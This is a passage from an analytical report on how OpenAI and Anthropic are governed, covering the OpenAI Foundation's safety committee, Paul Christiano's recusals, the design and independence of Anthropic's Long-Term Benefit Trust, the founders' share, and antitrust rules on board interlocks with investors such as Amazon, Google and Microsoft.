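Part-time oversight can work if the members have an independent source of information. The audit committees of American listed companies are also part-time, but the law requires outside auditors to report directly to them. The Safety and Security Committee could arrange something similar by hiring a few engineers or commissioning its own tests. The Foundation can afford this, or could use its right to free support from OpenAI Group, so if the committee still has no staff, it is because the Foundation's board has chosen not to provide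 them.

Because the committee has no staff of its own, it depends more on OpenAI's safety employees, whose position has become less secure. By August 2026, OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and two other bodies a week after OpenAI dismissed them. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, all three deny leaking information to the press and maintain that they acted within the company's norms. They also warn that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

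The letter gives only the dismissed employees' side, and OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for its decision. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking up if they do not know which conduct the company punished. That would particularly hurt the committee, which may have no other way to learn about a problem that executives have overlooked or played down.

Outside researchers could give the committee another source of information. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors would be most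 useful to the committee if they could report their findings to it without first clearing them with management.

### Paul Christiano's two roles

Christiano brings technical knowledge that the committee needs. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he is a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Like Kolter, he is a nonvoting observer on OpenAI Group's board, so he can hear about the company's plans without sharing responsibility for its commercial decisions.

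In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that AI developers, including OpenAI, are not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stresses that these are rough personal estimates. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly, and he wants the public to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee would have to disclose much more about its own decisions to meet that standard.

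Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Federal law may require some of these recusals, since it bars government employees from taking part in matters that affect the finances of an organisation they direct.

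The first part of the recusal keeps him from evaluating OpenAI for the government while helping to oversee it for the Foundation. The second part protects OpenAI's competitors. If he kept evaluating their models, he could learn about their unreleased products, and they might doubt that a director of the charity that controls OpenAI would assess them fairly. Even with the recusal, he still knows what he learned about them before September, though he can refuse to use it.

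The government loses more than the committee does, because it loses Christiano's help with evaluating advanced models, the work he did at CAISI and knows best. He also will not see CAISI's findings on OpenAI's models through his government job, so the committee must get them from the company or from CAISI itself.

The recusal from "OpenAI-related matters" does not clearly cover government standards for all AI developers, although those standards would affect OpenAI. If Christiano helped write them, he would be shaping rules for a company that his committee oversees.

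The Foundation announced no matching recusal for Christiano's work on its board. He could have a conflict if, for example, the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, because he would be judging a deal with the government he advises. OpenAI's reported proposal to give the US government a 5% stake would create a bigger problem. If the dual directors left the decision on the Foundation's shares to a committee of Kolter and Christiano, Christiano would be helping to make that decision while advising the government that stood to receive the shares. If he also stepped aside, only Kolter would remain, and such a committee needs at least two members.

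## Anthropic's trust, founders and directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shares no members with Anthropic's board, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company the foundation controls. The trustees own no Anthropic shares. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors but takes no part in running the business. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven founders gained a special share that lets them outvote all other shareholders on most matters. With the employees' support, they can also overrule the Trust.

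### The 2023 design

Anthropic included an early version of the Trust in its investment documents in 2021 and created the Trust itself in 2023. In its announcement that year, Anthropic noted that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by negotiating prices and terms, but people who never deal with the company can't, even though a dangerous AI model could harm them too. A public benefit corporation's directors are allowed to protect these people, but nobody outside the company can force them to. Anthropic therefore created the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder", one with no money at stake.

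That stockholder is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it exists to pursue a goal rather than to benefit named people, as most trusts do. The Trust shares Anthropic's goal of building and running advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances this goal with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. Their duty is therefore closer to that of a PBC's directors than to that of a charity's directors, and a trustee who always put safety ahead of returns would arguably be misunderstanding it.

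The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, now a single share, which lets it elect and remove directors but gives it no claim on profits. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust gains nothing when the company's share price rises, so it has no financial reason to favour taking risks for profit. The share also provides no income that the Trust could use to hire its own experts.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on rare, extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. They also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions.

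The company must tell the Trust in advance about certain major actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Advance notice gives the trustees time to press their case with the directors, who cast the votes. The Trust can therefore block important decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block them.

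### The slow route to a majority

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's own lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out how the Trust would gain its board seats in stages. It would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, depending on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few overseers and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an experimental design. But its founders and investors would make many of its formative decisions before the Trust had much say.

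The trustees were slow to use even the power they had to elect directors. They could have elected their first director in 2023 but did not choose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, until 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed. According to the dates in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the last step of the timetable took effect in November 2024, but the Trust's appointees did not make up a majority of the board until April 14, 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

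The trustees left a seat unused for about 17 months while Anthropic grew to a $965 billion valuation. They can say in their defence that they met the four-year deadline, and that a hurried choice of director would have been worse than a late one.

When Anthropic announced the majority, it was not obvious which four directors it was counting. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were clearly the Trust's choices. The fourth appears to have been Chris Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff who had joined in February. The company's charter reserved two seats for directors elected by common shareholders, and loops assigns these to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, and her brother Dario, the chief executive. That leaves Liddell by elimination. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston instead thought the fourth was probably Daniela Amodei. If he was right,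 one of the directors who were supposed to make management answer to the Trust would have been a member of management.

The Trust's majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on May 22 and left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so his side would have won any other vote that split the board along those lines. The Trust had still not filled the seat in early October, by which time Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special share. There is no public evidence that the board split over that share, but the Trust lacked a majority while the company prepared the largest change to its governance since 2023.

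### How independent the trustees are

According to Anthropic, trustees hold no equity, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. A trustee therefore cannot get richer by letting the company take a profitable risk, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Conflicts can still arise from a trustee's other work, past funders or future career.

| Trustee | Main outside role | Time on the Trust |
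|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organisation | Left in December 2023 because of possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Left by April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023; had left by July 2026 |
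| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to early 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026; left for a job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist at the Brookings Institution, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
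| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist at Harvard and member of JASON, a group that advises the US government | Since October 2026 |

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their successors by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, explains that they must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice. Anthropic says the trustees are chosen "in consultation with the company". The company can therefore object to a choice but cannot veto it. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and one who upset the company would depend on the other trustees, not the board, for another term.

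Several of the first trustees had links to people who helped fund Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic in 2021 and was the main donor to Open Philanthropy, which made grants to RAND and to the effective altruism organisations Robinson ran. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, co-founded Open Philanthropy. These links gave no trustee a stake in Anthropic's profits, and the funders had supported work on AI risk since before Anthropic existed. But the head of an organisation that relies on grants may hesitate to upset a major funder's friends and family. The links matter less now that Shah is the only original trustee left.

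Matheny and Christiano resolved their conflicts by leaving, which protected the Trust's independence but removed two of the trustees who knew most about AI safety. Kingston points out that their successors had more expertise in foreign policy and economics than in the danger of losing control of AI, though Bernanke has endorsed a book that warns of that danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The people best able to judge whether a model is dangerous often work for AI companies, governments or organisations that try to influence either, so a strict rule on conflicts makes these experts harder to recruit.

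Fontaine, like Matheny, runs an organisation that publishes on national security and technology policy, which can affect Anthropic's sales to governments and its competition with Chinese developers. It is hard to see why Matheny's conflict was disqualifying if Fontaine's is not. Their organisations may have been working on different things, or the two men may have judged their conflicts differently. A published standard would let outsiders check whether the difference in outcome was justified.

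Cuéllar's departure raises a more serious doubt. He joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). He avoided a direct overlap by leaving the Trust before joining management, but someone who hopes to work for a company has a personal reason to please its executives, even without owning shares. Cuéllar may not have considered the job until shortly before he took it, and he had already announced plans to leave Carnegie. Barring former trustees from jobs at Anthropic for, say, two years would remove that doubt.

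Trustees can also become too involved in the work they oversee. Anthropic has said that Bernanke will advise on its economic research, among other areas. Advice on employment statistics probably does little harm. It would do more harm if a trustee advised executives on how to release a model and later had to judge whether the directors should have stopped them.

### The founders' share

Before the listing, Anthropic's founders had no extra votes, and Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). Going public could have exposed them to pressure from outside investors who wanted higher profits. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in September 2026 the company asked shareholders to give the seven founders collective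 control of most votes.

The resulting structure, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes, has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
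| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Even if every Class A shareholder opposed the founders' candidate, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more shares to the public does not change this. Outside shareholders therefore cannot elect a director against the wishes of both the founders and the Trust. Before the listing, investors with voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders now decide that seat too, unless they disagree among themselves.

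Founder control is common at technology companies. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because a group holds the controlling vote. While all seven founders remain, four must agree on how to use it. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders decide the result.

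No founder can control the vote alone, but the founders can control it together without keeping much of their wealth in Anthropic. A founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say. The founders' share loses its power once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust would keep its four seats and Class A shareholders would elect the other three. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic in practice until their share loses its power, and the Trust to run it afterwards.

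### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic created the Trust, it allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and the majority required would rise as the Trust gained more board seats. But the company did not publish the Trust's agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If Amazon, Google and a few funds could abolish the Trust, its directors might avoid testing its power.

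Under Anthropic's earlier charter, changing the Trust's provisions without its consent took 75% of the voting power, which rose to 85% in November 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. The wiki adds that the earlier charter also allowed the change if majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock approved it, and that the 75% excluded non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own shares. Amazon and Google were therefore less of a threat than critics feared, because their large holdings carried no votes. The alternative route was a more realistic danger, since the founders and investors could have used it together without needing the support of nearly all other stockholders.

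By September 2026 the charter no longer let stockholders overrule the Trust. The Trust's special stock could become ordinary stock only if the trustees consented and large majorities of several share classes approved. From this, loops concluded that any way to override the trustees must be in the Trust's unpublished agreement, and called on Anthropic to release that agreement and a voting agreement to which the Trust seemed to be a party.

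Anthropic filed its plans for the listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission four days after the Wall Street Journal article appeared in German. The filing's 33 exhibits include the agreements governing the Trust and the founders' group, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees support them.

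The change matters more than the percentages suggest. Under the 85% rule, the founders and employees would have needed the support of almost every voting outside investor. They can now act without outside investors, who can't act without them. This protects the Trust better from outside investors but leaves it more exposed to the founders and employees of the company it is supposed to check.

The employees' role makes this less alarming than if the founders decided alone. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in May 2026, and many joined because they cared about AI safety. They vote through Class E shares, which give them no claim on profits and a vote only on certain protections. Employees who leave for a competitor lose these shares, so a rival could not gain influence over the Trust by hiring Anthropic's staff.

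The same rule denies a say to employees who leave for another AI developer in protest, although they may know most about what went wrong. Those who stay also have reasons to side with management, since their other Anthropic shares may be worth a lot of money and executives decide their promotions. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all the employees backed Sam Altman against the nonprofit's board, though they had no formal vote. Anthropic has given its employees a vote, which would let them settle such a dispute without threatening to quit but does not make them more likely to support the overseers.

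### If the Trust and the founders disagreed about a release

Suppose Anthropic's executives plan to release a model in two weeks, and the trustees think it could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The trustees cannot forbid the release. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's filing gives the Trust no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. An ordinary release is also not among the actions that loops lists as requiring notice, so the trustees may depend on executives or directors to tell them about the danger in time.

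The trustees would have to persuade the board. If the Trust's four directors all agreed, they could outvote the other three, order the executives to wait, and replace the chief executive if he refused. But these directors do not take orders from the Trust. As directors of a PBC, they must weigh the danger against stockholders' interests themselves, and they could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the trustees.

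The trustees could then remove their directors and elect others. This is their strongest power, but it is hard to use within a two-week deadline. They would have to agree among themselves, find qualified people willing to take over in a crisis, and give the new directors time to study the model. The executives could release it in the meantime. The new board could then withdraw the model, but could not undo the harm or take back what users had learned.

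The Trust also does not fully control its fourth seat, which according to Zinner requires an additional approval under the prospectus. The Trust can fill three seats by itself, the same number that the founders' share controls, so the board could split three against three if the fourth stood empty for lack of that approval. Before the listing, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie as chief executive, and if the same rule applies now, the release would go ahead. The Trust's delay in replacing Kreps therefore mattered, because the Trust could win with four directors in place but would probably lose with three.

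If the Trust's directors did stop the release, the founders could ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust. That would also take time, but the model would stay unreleased in the meantime. The founders would also have to explain to a staff that includes many safety researchers why they wanted to weaken the Trust over a warning about biological weapons. They might win the vote if the trustees' evidence was weak or if competitors had already released similar models, but winning would be much harder if Anthropic's own safety tests supported the trustees.

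The founders have the advantage before a release because they run the company, while the Trust can act only through others. The advantage shifts to the Trust once a united board majority has ordered a delay. Either side could still lose if the staff turned against it, as happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023.

The trustees could also take their case to the public. Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report, which it plans to repeat annually, ends with a commentary from the Trust. This is useful, but a yearly commentary would come too late for a dispute about next week's release, so the trustees would need to speak separately. Investors and regulators would find it hard to ignore a public warning from a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

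The founders might instead want to hold back a profitable model while the Trust's directors thought they were being too cautious. The directors could vote to release it, but they could hardly make the founders and their researchers do the work. The founders' share would prevent outside shareholders from electing three directors who wanted faster growth. This is the best argument for giving founders so much power, but it assumes that they will remain more cautious than the market. If they don't, their share still protects them from everyone except the Trust.

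### Directors' other interests

Anthropic's directors in May 2026 included the Amodeis and several people with important outside jobs, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*. Daniela Amodei is now both president and chair of the board. The chair normally leads the board in supervising the chief executive, who is her brother. She also helps manage the company and owns a large stake in it. The Trust's directors can outvote the siblings, but the chair usually has a strong influence on what the board discusses and when.

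Razavi works for Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic. Her fund gains when the company's value rises, so her interests mostly match those of other shareholders, but she may want a quicker return than those who plan to hold for decades.

Narasimhan's role at Novartis is more likely to cause specific conflicts. Anthropic has opened a life sciences laboratory, and its Public Benefit Report describes how Claude designed small proteins of a kind used in many medicines. Novartis could become Anthropic's customer, research partner or competitor. Narasimhan could fairly easily recuse himself from a decision on a contract with Novartis, but he would find it harder to avoid every discussion of Anthropic's plans for drug research, where his experience would also be most useful.

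Kreps's case shows how such a conflict can affect control of the company. His announcement, as loops describes it, left his reason for leaving unclear, but loops presumes it was a conflict of interest. IBM, which sells its own AI products, had agreed in December 2025 to buy his company, Confluent. If that was the reason, Kreps was right to resign, since regular recusal would have left him little to do. His departure hurt the Trust because it had no replacement ready.

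The largest related-party transactions involve Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing power and owned 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock after the listing. Both have a strong interest in the directors' decisions, with or without a board seat.

Stock exchanges usually require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to let them handle executive pay and nominations. Anthropic is exempt because it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. It must still have an independent audit committee. The usual reason for the exemption is that a controlling owner has enough money at stake to watch the managers carefully. That reasoning makes little sense at Anthropic, where the main controlling shares have no financial value and the people behind one of them are the managers.

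The exemption may change little for now, because Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan do not work for Anthropic and the Trust can keep choosing outsiders. But Anthropic could stop having a majority of independent directors without breaking Nasdaq's rules, whereas the attorneys general's conditions require OpenAI Group to keep one. The exemption also matters for the committee that receives advance notice of new trustees. If executives sat on it, they would be consulted about the people who supervise them.

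### The founders' fortunes and the Public Benefit Fund

When Anthropic filed for its listing, each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price.

The pledge weakens the founders' conflict of interest but does not end it. If delaying a model reduced the share price by 10%, a founder's full holding would lose $2 billion in value. A founder who had given away 80% would personally lose about $400 million, and charities would bear the rest. A founder who expected the donated money to do great good might still want to avoid the charities' loss, for the same reason that a director of the OpenAI Foundation might want its shares to rise.

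A shareholder can give shares away and still control their votes. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vote the Anthropic shares held by two charities. These votes add little while the founders agree, because the founders' special share already decides the result. They could matter if the founders were deadlocked, since the special share would then follow the Class A vote, or if that share lost its power.

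The founders' pledges could also affect trustees. Together, the pledged shares were worth more than $110 billion at the offer price, which could make the founders some of the largest donors in the world. Shah runs a global health charity and Fontaine runs a think tank, both of which need donations. Either trustee could have a conflict, even without owning Anthropic stock, if their organisation asked a founder for a grant. The Trust could ban such grants while a trustee serves, or at least publish them.

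Anthropic itself has become a potential donor. In October 2026, it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which received 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares, about 5% of the company, worth around $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The Fund might make large gifts to nonprofits or give money directly to people, such as workers whose jobs AI has replaced. It cannot use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

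Anthropic says that it, its founders and its employees have dedicated roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The Fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledges for about 8%, which leaves around 7% for employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching shares. Only the Fund's 5% is held by a body the company set up for this purpose, and that body is not a charity.

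The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form so it could give in ways that a charity might find difficult. But charity law does not restrict the Fund's money to charitable purposes, whereas it does restrict the OpenAI Foundation's. Unless the Fund's own rules are just as strict, protection of the money depends largely on Anthropic's board. Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund when it announced the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

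The arrangement has one advantage over OpenAI's. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company and depends on its share price for nearly all its wealth, so a costly safety decision reduces what the Foundation can give away. At Anthropic, the Trust elects most of the directors and the Fund holds the money. The trustees would lose nothing if the directors they elected stopped a profitable release, even though the Fund might lose billions.

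## Investors, suppliers and competitors in the boardroom

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes and neither company has a seat on its board. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models to their cloud customers, and build models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these overlapping roles, which Microsoft also has, create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Microsoft has long had a similar relationship with OpenAI.

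Amazon's roles give it conflicting interests in Anthropic. As a shareholder, it gains when Anthropic makes more money. As a supplier, it gains when Anthropic spends more on computing, even wastefully. As a reseller, it wants a larger share of each sale, and as a competitor, it could benefit from Anthropic's setbacks or from knowing its plans. A director who worked for Amazon would bring all these interests into the boardroom, though Amazon can still pursue them through its contracts without one.

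### Whom section 8 of the Clayton Act bars

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce it, explain in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that a violation does not require proof of harm. The law aims to remove the opportunity for competitors to coordinate decisions or exchange secrets.

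The ban applies only if each company has more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. Even then, it does not apply if any one of these is true:

- Either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200.
- Either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales.
- Each company's competing sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

The FTC adjusts the dollar amounts every year, most recently in *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026). A person who was eligible when elected has a year to leave if a later change makes the interlock illegal.

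Because section 8's exception is based on percentages, a large company can share a director with a competitor even when its competing sales are large in dollar terms. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also runs Sierra. Suppose OpenAI had total sales of $40 billion, including $500 million from AI agents that competed with Sierra's. Those agents would make up only 1.25% of OpenAI's sales, so section 8 would allow the overlap even if Sierra sold nothing but competing agents. If OpenAI's competing sales reached $1 billion, or 2.5%, the exception would no longer apply.

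Section 8 doesn't exempt charities, which can be corporations too. But OpenAI Group runs the business and the OpenAI Foundation sells almost nothing, so a court might have to decide whether to count the Group's sales as the Foundation's. That question hardly matters for the nine people who sit on both boards, since OpenAI Group is plainly a business. It would matter if Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, who are directors only of the Foundation, joined a competitor's board. The wording of the law fits Anthropic's trustees even less well, because they are not directors of a corporation.

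Kolter and Christiano are also non-voting observers on OpenAI Group's board. Section 8 mentions only directors and officers, but the DOJ and FTC argue that it also covers observers (The Star, *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit*, 2025). Their argument fits the law's purpose, since an observer can pass on secrets as easily as a director can. It also has some support from courts, which have refused to let a company avoid section 8 by giving its agent on a competitor's board a different title.

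However, a government brief is not a court ruling, and Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) describes the agencies as advocating an expansion of the law. The agencies have still had some success without a ruling. In December 2024, under DOJ scrutiny, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of Epic Games, a video game developer, and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers there on its own.

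### Microsoft's and Apple's seats at OpenAI

Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. Microsoft therefore had no link to OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed Sam Altman with almost no warning that November. After Altman returned, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, filled by Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president responsible for partnerships.

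The observer seat made Microsoft more likely to hear about trouble early but did not guarantee it. The directors who dismissed Altman had kept their own chair, Greg Brockman, out of the decision, and they could have excluded an observer too.

An observer creates a worse conflict than a director in one respect, because observers do not normally owe a director's duty of loyalty to the company. A Microsoft executive on OpenAI's board would have owed a duty to OpenAI as well as to Microsoft. As an observer, Templeton could hear about OpenAI's plans while owing loyalty only to Microsoft, which sold competing products.

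Apple agreed in June 2024 to build ChatGPT into its devices. The press soon reported that Apple would also get an observer seat on OpenAI's board and had chosen Phil Schiller, a senior executive, to fill it. With both Microsoft and Apple observing, OpenAI's directors would have had to discuss their dealings with each company in front of the other, or keep asking one of the observers to leave.

In July 2024, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, and Apple did not take the one it had been expecting. Microsoft told OpenAI that it no longer needed an observer because the new board had made progress, but antitrust pressure probably mattered more. In January, the FTC had ordered Microsoft and OpenAI to describe any board seats or oversight rights that came with Microsoft's investment, and Reuters reported that Microsoft left to stave off scrutiny.

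Microsoft kept much of the seat's benefit. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that, according to a spokesperson, Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its partners and investors.

In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk alleged that Hoffman's and Templeton's positions had violated section 8. OpenAI replied that the claim was moot because both had left. The DOJ and FTC disagreed, arguing that a company could create another illegal interlock and might still hold secrets it learned through the first. They cited *TRW v. FTC* (1981), in which an appeals court held that the case was not moot even though a director had resigned and sworn to avoid such positions in future. The agencies took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true.

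### What the FTC found in the partnerships

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The five companies had to hand over contracts and internal documents, and provided information up to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the FTC often says only that "at least one" partnership included a term, so readers can't always tell which company had which right. The staff reached no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law.

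At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. A commercial partner may therefore have had a right to advance notice much like the Trust's at Anthropic. The FTC found that partners varied in how much they used these rights.

At least one developer also had to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those it sold directly, and could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. A developer under these terms could still withhold a dangerous model everywhere, but the terms might prevent a gradual release, in which it first offers a model to a few direct customers and watches how they use it.

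The cloud companies also learned a great deal about their partners' businesses. At least one could see its partner's customer count and weekly changes in revenue. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Engineers working together daily can learn far more about a model than a board observer would in a meeting.

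Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology help explain its influence in November 2023, when it had no seat on OpenAI's board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". The directors therefore faced a partner that could hire OpenAI's staff and keep developing its technology.

Leaving such a partner can be slow and expensive. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that leaves may have to find new machines and rewrite software.

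The developers received benefits including discounted computing, technical help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. In exchange, they committed to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself, which limited the risk of investing.

### Enforcement since January 2025

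Lina Khan chaired the FTC when it opened the study and joined the DOJ's brief. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, was already a commissioner. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Disconnecting Companies* (2025), he wrote in a concurring statement with Melissa Holyoak that he would have left out the brief's argument about section 5 of the FTC Act, a broader ban on unfair competition. His objection did not extend to enforcing section 8.

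In September 2025, three people left the board of Sevita Health after the FTC objected that they also served on the board of Beacon Specialized Living Services, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates*. In *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, the same law firm expected the new administration to look more closely at AI companies.

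However, Section 8 is of little use against Amazon's or Google's position at Anthropic, because neither has a director or observer there. Anyone challenging those positions would have to use another part of antitrust law, such as the ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and show that the contracts harmed competition. That is much harder than showing that one person sits on two boards.

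### What Anthropic's suppliers get from their contracts

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven suppliers and technology companies bought $26 billion of its stock in a private sale at the offer price. Google and Nvidia each bought about $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The others were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Amazon did not take part, but its existing stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Google's stake, including its new shares, was worth about $147 billion.

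The companies in the private sale bought Anthropic's Class N shares, the same non-voting class that Amazon holds. These generally gain votes only when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The suppliers' contracts give them other kinds of influence:

| Company | Stock | Sales to Anthropic | Further financing for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion of spending by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity |
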